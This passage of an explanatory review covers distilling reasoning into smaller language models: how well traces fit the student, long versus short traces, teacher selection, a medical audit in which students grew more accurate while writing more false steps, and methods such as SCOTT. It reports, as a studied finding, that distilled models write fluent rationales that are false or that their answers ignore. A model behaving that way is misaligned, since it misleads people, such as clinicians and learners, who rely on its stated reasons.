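Improbable tokens get the strongest corrections in training, and in the second sentence many of these corrections go to "as one readily sees", which has nothing to do with multiplication. Poor fit can also cause problems after training, when the student is in use. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes correct traces, which lead to the right answer, from reachable ones, in which the student could plausibly have written every step itself. An unfamiliar style makes exposure bias worse because the student's small deviations from it add up over a long trace.

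However, a low starting loss doesn't prove that the data is good. A student learns little from text it would have written anyway, and fluent text can be just as easy to predict when it is false.

### Human solutions compared with a model's

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that fit matters. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open Google model, and picked one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They trained students of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on these traces or on human solutions. They also had the Gemma teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the logical steps.

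The table gives each student's best score as a share of test problems solved. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Test | Student | Human | Right answers | Wrong answers | Paraphrased human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
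| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 | – |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 | – |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | – |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 | – |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
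| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.36 | 0.16 | – |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.38 | 0.21 | – |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.34 | 0.18 | – |

Gemma-2-2B scored 0.17 on MATH-500 after training on human solutions, the same as it had scored before training when its prompt included four worked examples. Training on model-written traces raised that score by six points when the traces had right answers and by two when they had wrong ones. The student's starting loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the traces with right answers and 0.58 on those with wrong answers, so both kinds of trace fitted the student much better than the human solutions did.

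The two-point gain from training on wrong answers is too small to mean much by itself. With 500 problems and an accuracy of about 0.2, the standard error of a score is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 500), or 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is up to 2.5 points. When Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, accuracy averaged 0.162 for human solutions, 0.183 for wrong answers and 0.223 for right ones, with little variation between runs. The order is repeatable on these 500 problems, but the repeats don't show that it would hold on another 500.

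Reporting only the best score also makes some of the data look better than it is. For the Llama student on MATH-500, the best score was 0.23 with wrong answers and 0.19 with human solutions, but the averages over all runs were 0.15 and 0.17. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages follow the same order as the best scores, at 0.14 for human solutions, 0.16 for wrong answers and 0.19 for right ones. Qwen, which solved 53% of the problems before training, did best with the human solutions.

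The gaps on GSM8K are far too large to be noise on a test of 1,319 problems. But each training set had only 594 examples, because the teacher got so few GSM8K problems wrong that the researchers had only 594 wrong traces, and they cut the other two sets to match. A student probably learns more about how to lay out a solution than about arithmetic from so few examples. The human solutions in the paper's own GSM8K prompts are terse and contain calculator notes such as "2/2=<<2/2=1>>1", while the model's traces explain each calculation in ordinary sentences. If the training copies had the same notes, the human solutions were at a disadvantage that has little to do with who wrote the reasoning. On the full GSM8K training set, Magister and colleagues' largest student did only two points better with PaLM's rationales than with human ones.

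### What paraphrasing changes

Paraphrasing is a better test of fit because it changes the wording but keeps the reasoning. It helped in all five table rows that have a score. Gemma-2-9B gained seven points, and its paraphrased human solutions beat the teacher's correct traces. Qwen gained 18 points on MBPP, well beyond what chance would explain even with only 200 test tasks.

Fit may not explain all of this. On the MATH problems, paraphrasing lowered the perplexity of the human solutions only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of 0.03 in average loss. The gap in starting loss between human solutions and the teacher's correct traces was 0.29. Paraphrasing thus closed about a tenth of the gap in fit but gave Gemma-2-2B half of the gain in accuracy. (The comparison is rough. A starting loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.4, not 4.0, so the researchers must have measured the two in different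 ways.)

The rewriting can also change more than style. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, the problem is to find the probability that a random point in a square lies within one unit of the centre. The human solution ends with the answer, π/16, and the paraphrase adds a line beginning "Final Answer", as the prompt specified. A student that learns to follow the requested format may score higher without reasoning any better.

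If a project already has human solutions, paraphrasing them with a model is still worth trying. This costs about as much as having a model write a short solution, and the human original supplies the reasoning. The paraphrasing model can introduce errors, so someone should check a sample.

### Nonsense that fits well

The researchers also had the Gemma teacher write completely flawed solutions on purpose. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many are needed for 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such traces with correct-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures:

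| Training data | MATH-500 | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Right answers, none deliberately flawed | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 25% flawed | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 50% flawed | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 75% flawed | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 100% flawed | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The starting loss barely changes from the second row to the last, but accuracy falls by 15 points. The paper's title continues "When Distribution Matters More Than Correctness", yet in this table correctness makes a bigger difference than the change from human to model-written solutions. The student predicted the invented formulas as easily as real ones, so starting loss does not help detect bad reasoning.

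The Countdown results support the same conclusion. Both sets of traces came from the same teacher and obeyed the rules of the game, but the Gemma student scored 0.36 after training on traces with right answers and 0.16 after training on traces with wrong ones. With 1,000 test problems, that gap is too large to be chance. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, one correct trace takes 86 − 50 = 36, adds 63 and subtracts 42. The wrong trace for the same problem ends on 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. Every wrong trace ends on an equation that misses its target, so the student gets no example of a successful search, whereas wrong traces in ordinary mathematics often contain a usable method.

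Chandra and colleagues read ten MATH traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers from the Gemma teacher to see how much of the reasoning was usable. Four of the traces with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. One problem asks in how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if they must take English and at least one of two mathematics courses. A trace with the right answer listed the same combination of courses three times, counted three ways each time and reached 9 by luck. A trace with the wrong answer split the cases properly but twice wrote 6 for the number of ways to pick two courses from three, and got 15. The final-answer filter keeps the first trace and discards the second. Ten traces are too few for a reliable rate, since four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to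 74%, but the examples explain why the two kinds of trace gave such similar results on MATH.

### Small students and long traces

A trace can also suit a student badly because it is too long or too advanced. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to MATH problems and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared short solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with those from a teacher with 3 billion. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved.

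| Student | Long traces minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +3.7 | +0.5 |
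| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +3.8 | +4.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse after training on long traces than on short ones, and all five larger students did better. The losses also appear on the larger tests taken alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 41.6% on MATH after long traces and 52.3% after short ones.

The evidence that small students need small teachers is much weaker. Most of the 3.5-point loss for the smallest Qwen student comes from the AMC, a competition test on which it solved five fewer of the 40 problems. With two other pairs of teachers, from the Gemma and Llama families, the gaps for students of up to 3 billion parameters ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points.

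Li and colleagues suggest that small students do best on text close to their own distribution, but they did not measure the starting loss. They found that the mathematics-specialised version of the 1.5-billion-parameter student had a smaller gap on long traces than the general version, so missing knowledge may be part of the problem. Training on long traces also changed the students' use of words such as "wait" and "but" more than their mathematical vocabulary.

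The proposed remedy, Mix Distillation, is to train on one-fifth long traces and four-fifths short ones, or on one-fifth traces from a large teacher and four-fifths from a small one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with the mixture of lengths, compared with 43.4 for short traces and 40.3 for long ones. Mixing teachers gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 for the large teacher and 39.4 for the small one. For a Llama student of the same size, the mixtures scored about two points higher than the better single source. Mixing seems to keep some of the useful habits of long traces without most of their length. Responses averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture.

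These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the one-fifth share by comparing scores on the same five tests. Three AMC problems also account for more than half of the Qwen student's 2.5-point advantage over short traces.

### How far more data helps

Li and colleagues used at most 7,500 traces per student, which is close to the worst possible number. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained nine students on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's correct traces. After 8,000 traces, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 50% to 45% on three mathematics tests, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student fell from 24% to about 6%.

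Training on more traces repaired most of the damage. The 14-billion-parameter student was well above its starting level after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter student needed 32,000 traces to get slightly above its starting level. Two students had still not recovered after 220,000 traces. The half-billion-parameter Qwen scored 11%, down from 14%, and the Gemma student scored 15%.

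Luo and colleagues think that students copy the style of long traces before they learn to reason that way. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen students reconsidered their work in about 75% of responses, up from under 5%. In the two students with reported lengths, those responses were around 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

Longer responses offer more chances for mistakes. Even at 99.5% accuracy per calculation, the chance of an error-free response falls from 90% with 20 calculations to 55% with 120. The researchers tested this on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, which needs no clever plan. The 7-billion-parameter student's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Good reasoning models avoid this problem by catching their mistakes, but the students with little training often wrote "wait", restated the equation and made a similar mistake.

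Some students get stuck repeating themselves and never finish their answers. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long DeepSeek traces for about 1,000 questions. Repetition caused over 60% of its wrong responses.

The gap for small students is therefore partly due to a shortage of data. A project with a few thousand traces and a student of 3 billion parameters or fewer should use short rationales or a mix of short and long ones. With tens of thousands of traces, long rationales become reasonable for students of about 1.5 billion parameters and up. That lower limit can shift too, since Griot and colleagues' 0.8-billion-parameter student, trained on over 280,000 traces, did better with full traces than with shortened ones.

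### Predicting which teacher suits a student

A teacher's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train a student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on 5,000 traces from each of 11 teachers. The rank correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student's averaged 0.23, and the correlation between the teacher's size and the student's accuracy was 0.01. In Sun and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, the three teachers that did best on the task produced the students ranked 7th, 1st and 10th of 11.

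A strong teacher does not always harm a small student, though. In Yang and colleagues' results, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 29.6% with DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher and 34.2% with Qwen3-8B, its best teacher. A strong student also does not need a strong teacher. In their table, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 76.8% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, within a point of its best result, 77.4% with QwQ-32B, although the researchers describe the smaller teacher as ineffective for that student.

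When all the traces come from one teacher, their fit to the student predicts its performance after training well. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) divided each teacher's correct-answer traces into thirds by their probability under a 7-billion-parameter student. Before training, the student averaged 0.353 on seven mathematics tests. Training on the least probable third of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces lowered this to 0.292, and training on the most probable third raised it to 0.368. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, the corresponding scores were 0.320 and 0.382. Because all these traces had the right answer, this is good evidence that correct reasoning can suit a student badly, though the more probable traces may also have come from easier problems.

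Fit is a poorer guide for choosing between teachers. Just and colleagues compared three teachers and found that Qwen3-32B's traces were the most probable under the student but produced the worst student. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 teachers for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K. The student's final accuracy had a correlation of only 0.44 with its starting loss and 0.11 with the teacher's own accuracy. The student reached only 4% accuracy when trained on its own output, which is by definition typical of it.

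Yang and colleagues found out why. These are six of the teachers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, in order of starting loss:

| Teacher | Starting loss | Student's accuracy | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 | 3.09 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 | 3.00 |
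| gpt-oss-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 | 3.83 |

The best teachers are in the middle. Text with a very low loss is too familiar to teach much, and text with a very high loss is too strange to imitate. The *rank-surprisal ratio* in the last column is an attempt to find the useful middle. A token's surprisal is its loss, −log *p*. Its rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, where 1 is the most probable. The ratio for a trace is

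> Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.11, or about 9.5. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is still the student's second choice has a ratio of 2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.9. One with a probability of 0.0005 and rank 100 has a ratio of 100 ÷ 7.6, or 13. The measure therefore favours text that the student would probably not have written but would have considered.

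Across the 11 teachers, this ratio's correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the starting loss. The correlation for the starting loss was 0.24 for the 14-billion-parameter student and 0.70 for the 3-billion-parameter one, so fit seems to matter more for small students. With only 11 teachers, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be chance. The ratio's correlation also depends on capping the rank at 100, and it falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. There is stronger support from a test that used the ratio to pick one trace per problem from 33 candidates. The 3-billion-parameter student reached 34.8% with these traces, compared with 27.9% with randomly chosen traces and 28.9% with the lowest-loss traces.

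Other measures have done well in their inventors' tests and less well elsewhere. Panigrahi and colleagues' score, GRACE, uses gradients, the parameter changes that each trace would cause in the student. It favours teachers whose traces would cause small changes, and penalises changes that one group of traces would cause but the rest rarely would. Its correlation was 0.86 on short solutions, but Yang and colleagues measured an average of 0.59 on long traces. Just and colleagues scored each step using only the problem and a few earlier steps, so that a long trace could not become predictable merely by repeating its own style. This ranked their three teachers correctly, but across Yang and colleagues' 11 teachers a similar local score had an average correlation of 0.51, hardly better than ordinary starting loss.

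Measures of quality that ignore the student can do just as well. In the same comparison, a score based on how often certain words appear in the traces averaged 0.65. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.555 for data quality alone and 0.465 for an earlier score of how well data suits a student. Its own measure, which combines three features of the data and the student, did better than both.

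Nearly all of these tests used mathematics, so a project in medicine or law can't assume that any of the scores will work there. But the scores are cheap to try. Yang and colleagues got predictions from 200 traces per teacher that were as good as those from 5,000, and 200 traces from an open model cost a few dollars. A project can use the ratio to narrow its list to two or three teachers, then train a student on a few thousand traces from each and compare the results.

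## How sound the student's own reasoning is afterwards

Few researchers have checked the steps a student writes. On iGSM, tiny students sometimes reached right answers through invalid traces, but those problems were artificial. In the largest check so far of a pretrained student's steps, which was in medicine, the answers improved while the reasoning got much worse.

### An audit of medical reasoning

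In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its long thinking mode switched off, wrote two reasoning traces for each of 10,178 training questions. Every trace had to end on the right option, so the researchers showed the teacher the answer for 870 of the 20,356 traces (4.3%) because it kept getting the question wrong.

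They then had the student before training, the student after training and the teacher each answer 1,273 test questions once, and split the responses into steps. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. They gave it the question, the options and the correct answer, but not the rest of the response, and instructed it to ignore tone and confidence. The error rate excludes uncertain steps.

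| | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Steps per response | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives the same answer in 80% of its attempts, that answer should be right about 80% of the time. Training also appears to succeed by this measure.

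The error rate rose partly because the student wrote fewer correct steps. By Kimi's count, these fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per response, while wrong steps rose from 2.4 to 3.2. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the trained one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is false, so the share of false claims is lower than the error rate.

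The nine-point gain in majority-vote accuracy also required less new knowledge than its size suggests, because training mostly changed the outcome of close votes. The majority answer went from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer. The average share of correct answers among the 64 given to each question rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%.

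### Is the rise in errors real?

Jiang and colleagues found that the student wrote more false steps even on questions it got right. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

A judge that is given the answer might also mark a step wrong just for considering another diagnosis. When Kimi wasn't given the answer, the rate on 500 questions rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. Writing style doesn't explain the gap either. The gap was still 18.6 points after the researchers had the untrained student's numbered steps rewritten as prose and the trained student's prose rewritten as numbered steps.

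The best evidence comes from two clinicians, who each labelled the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One put the student's error rate at 22.8% before training and 35.8% after, and the other at 23.7% and 36.6%. They put the teacher's error rate at 4.4% and 8.3% respectively. If the steps were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the student's 13-point increase would be about 10 points either way, because there were only 150 steps per model. The labels therefore confirm that the student's error rate rose, but not by how much.

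The clinicians also marked a much smaller share of steps as wrong than Kimi did. The samples differ slightly, since the clinicians saw no headings and no steps that Kimi had rated uncertain, but Kimi was probably too strict, particularly with the trained student. The two smaller judges provide little further evidence because they gave no verdict on more than half the steps. Under the same instructions, both found a gap of about 8 points, but if all the unjudged steps were correct, the gap would be 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for the other.

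Other work gives similar reasons for caution. *StepGap* (2026), which looks for steps that lack evidence in answers drawn from several documents, reports a kappa of 0.284 for its automatic checker and 0.704 for human annotators. Medical judges may do better with a reference, though paying experts to write one adds to the cost. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a judge that received detailed expert rationales and caught flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

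Judging steps one at a time also counts mistakes that the model later corrects. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most wrong steps in reasoning traces never contribute to the final answer. In a manual check of such steps, the model had switched to another approach in 40% of cases and explicitly corrected itself in 33%. Counting corrected mistakes probably explains little of the medical result, because corrections made up only 6.8% of the student's steps before training and 8.2% after.

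### Other teachers, students and subjects

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with four more students, using 500 questions and one answer per question:

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
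| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The larger students' reasoning deteriorated less, presumably because those models contain more medical knowledge. Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher, raised the 8-billion-parameter student's error rate less, to 41.1%, but also raised its majority-vote accuracy less, to 78.8%.

The answer-shown traces caused some of the increase in errors. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without them, the average rise in errors per question fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. That is a large effect for 4.3% of the data, though Lee and colleagues also found such traces harmful in mathematics. Some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs, because Jiang and colleagues trained each student only once. The weaker teacher's data contained more answer-shown traces (11.0%)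 but led to fewer errors, so these traces can't be the main cause.

Mistral-7B is the exception. Before training, it answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and most of its steps were wrong. Jiang and colleagues think it was too weak to produce convincing but unfounded explanations, and that the teacher's traces gave it basic competence. After training, all three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters had error rates between 45% and 50%, so whether a student got better or worse depended mostly on its error rate before training. Even Mistral's improvement is doubtful, because Kimi labelled 0.1% of Mistral's steps uncertain before training and 14.9% after. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both times.

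Training can also make the student's reasoning worse without improving its answers. On MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, the MedQA student's accuracy barely changed (59.6% before training and 59.4% after), but its reasoning error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

Outside medicine, Jiang and colleagues trained separate students and found much smaller changes. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 92.4% to 92.6% and the rate of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. They don't count this as a repeat of the medical result because the teacher's rate, 8.8%, was higher than the untrained student's. Still, the trained student's rate was higher than both, which looks like a mild version of the same problem. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and the rate of wrong steps fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%.

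### Learning the form before the facts

A wrong number in a GSM8K solution usually makes the final answer wrong. A medical rationale contains many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and rejected diagnoses, and a correct multiple-choice answer confirms hardly any of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student learns to write like an expert faster than it learns the facts an expert would use, so it writes the kind of sentence the teacher would write at that point whether or not it has learned the facts that belong there.

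A student model easily picks up the form of the reasoning it is trained on. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the use of the word "wait" in reasoning across many models. Developers had fine-tuned 14 of them on reasoning traces, starting from base versions that didn't use the word this way, and 13 of the 14 picked it up.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the trained student picks an option first and then invents support for it. The probability of the student's eventual answer, measured before it wrote any reasoning, fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after training, whereas the rival explanation predicts a rise. The student also used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so readers cannot tell from its wording that it has become less reliable.

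None of this tests the main explanation directly. One test would be to break the teacher's traces into single claims and quiz the student on each before training. If the explanation is right, the trained student's false statements should mostly concern facts it didn't know beforehand, and a student trained only on traces whose facts it already knew should make far fewer false statements. Another test would be to measure style and factual accuracy in copies of the student saved during training. The student's style should resemble the teacher's early in training, while its factual accuracy improves later or not at all.

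The training method, as well as the data, may affect how sound the student's reasoning is. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a student trained with its own method to one trained with supervised fine-tuning, on questions that both answered correctly. The student trained with the paper's method wrote shorter traces with less repetition, and was less likely to continue after answering or to give several different answers.

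### Accuracy and calibration across 18 tasks

Jiang and colleagues' student became more accurate and better calibrated while its reasoning got worse. An earlier paper, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), shows that rationales don't reliably improve even accuracy or calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5, keeping only rationales that led to the right answer. Adding them lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18, but raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics sets.

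Rationales helped more on harder tasks. The researchers fitted a line relating this gain to the accuracy of a student trained on answers alone. If the slope is negative, as that trend requires, the line crosses zero at about 84%, so rationales would probably hurt a student that already scores higher than that without them.

Calibration improved on 12 tasks, and the gains in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this correlation to task difficulty, but some of it is probably arithmetic. A student trained on answers alone tends to repeat the same answer, so its confidence is near 100% and its calibration error is roughly 100% minus its accuracy. Anything that makes such a student more accurate also lowers its calibration error, even if its reasoning is bad.

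To find out why rationales hurt some tasks, the researchers replaced them with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the rationales' content. They then read 100 responses in which the student trained on rationales was wrong and the one trained on answers alone was right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, in 23 it restated the question, and in 2 the answer didn't follow from it. One question asks who wakes up late, given that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV. The student wrote that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and gave Hunter as the answer. Zhu and colleagues describe such responses as copying the form of reasoning without reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues give a similar description a year later.

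### When a student's traces train the next model

Filtering responses by their final answer is a weak safeguard when a distilled model becomes the teacher for another model. Among the responses in which Jiang and colleagues' trained student chose the right option, 40.5% of the steps were still wrong, compared with 50.3% of all its steps and 17.3% of the original teacher's. A second student would therefore train on much worse reasoning than the first did. Jiang and colleagues warn against using a distilled model as a teacher, but they did not train a second student to test the effect.

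In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own traces over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and Zhang fine-tuned it on those that passed a filter. The filter's step check recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people.

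| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and step check | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

Zhang concludes that training on right answers reached by bad reasoning holds a model back. In the first round, the step check rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. Most of these were probably sound, since human experts found a wrong step in only 3.5% of right-answer GSM8K solutions from the weaker models of 2024. The check also accepts a solution even if a fifth of its calculations are wrong.

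Another problem is that some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its responses within Zhang's 2,048-token limit, which probably cut many of them off. The model initially solved only 45.5% of MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B solved 95.2% in Lee and colleagues' tests. The unfiltered run also used about a sixth as many solutions in the first round as the run that filtered by answer. The step check evidently selected better training data in this experiment, but it's unclear whether sounder reasoning made the data better.

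*Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that when models also wrote their own questions, invalid questions became more common from round to round. Filtering by whether the model's answers agreed further raised the share of invalid questions in the training data, so agreement between answers evidently doesn't show that a question makes sense.

Some developers believe that students of already distilled models tend to get stuck in loops, which they call "breathing second-hand smoke". Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, repeats this claim and reports that two of five students started looping, one that had learned from Qwen3.8-Max and one from reconstructed traces. Wang trained each student only once and did not establish that they looped because their teacher was distilled, so the claim has little support beyond hearsay.

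A better test would use the design of *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which studies language rather than reasoning. It passes text through ten generations of models but trains each generation from the same base model, so any decline must come from the data. Researchers could do the same with medical traces and have clinicians review a sample of steps from every generation.

### Who is harmed by false reasons

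The trained student model is the better choice for someone who only wants the letter of the right option. The harm is to people who use the explanation, such as a medical student revising for an exam or a doctor who applies the stated rule to the next patient. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a student who has memorised that sudden confusion in elderly patients usually means delirium. That student will answer many exam questions correctly but fail when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. Some distilled models also give answers that don't depend on their stated rationale, so checking the rationale may be little help in predicting how the model will behave in the next case.

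In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how incorrect AI explanations affect learning. They had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings, some without help and others with different kinds of AI support. People who received correct advice with incorrect explanations did worse both while they had the AI's help and later, when they worked alone. They also reasoned less well about the task themselves.

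Wrong explanations seem to hurt people most when they know little about the subject. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe an earlier bird-identification experiment that found this pattern. In their own study, 200 people learned to predict an AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. They did worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the result at 85% was inconclusive. Written medical reasoning is too different from highlighted graphs for these thresholds to apply to it.

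Readers can't be relied on to notice bad reasoning either. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them. Each kind of explanation went to about 25 people, and half the answers were wrong. These percentages follow from the paper's results:

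| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their data support this only weakly, since the traces hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers. But people who read a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against the answer made people noticeably more sceptical.

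Specialists should do better, though not perfectly. The two clinicians in Jiang and colleagues' study gave different labels to 18% of the steps they checked, and most readers of a medical explanation will spend less time on each sentence than the clinicians did.

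## Training methods that tolerate or repair poor rationales

Filters remove some bad rationales, and paraphrasing or mixing long and short traces can make the rest easier to learn from. But ordinary fine-tuning still teaches the student to imitate every remaining token. Since 2023, researchers have also tried changing the training itself. Several of their methods deliberately use wrong rationales, and the methods now most common in industry need few or no stored rationales.

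### SCOTT: making the answer follow the rationale

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) first checked 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A student model trained on such text can learn to write a rationale and then ignore it when answering.

Their method first changes how the teacher writes. The teacher sees the question with the correct answer, and a second time with a wrong answer or none. It then picks each token by the score

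> log P(token | right answer) + log [P(token | right answer) ÷ P(token | wrong answer)]

Contrastive decoding favors tokens that depend on the answer. It scores each token by adding the log of its probability given the right answer to the log of the ratio between its probabilities given the right and wrong answers. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 with either answer, and another has 0.3 with the right answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. Ordinary decoding picks the first. Contrastive decoding picks the second, which scores −1.20 + 1.79 = 0.59, while the first scores −0.69. When asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher model originally wrote that "the back is not a fruit". With contrastive decoding, it wrote about needing the spine for support.

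In another sample of 100 rationales, annotators judged that 63% supported the answer, up from 48%. But the score doesn't measure whether a statement is true. In one of the paper's examples, the improved rationale is that a dozen pickles are bad for hypertension because they contain 0.5 grams of sodium and the daily limit is 2.4 grams, although those numbers, if anything, support the opposite answer.

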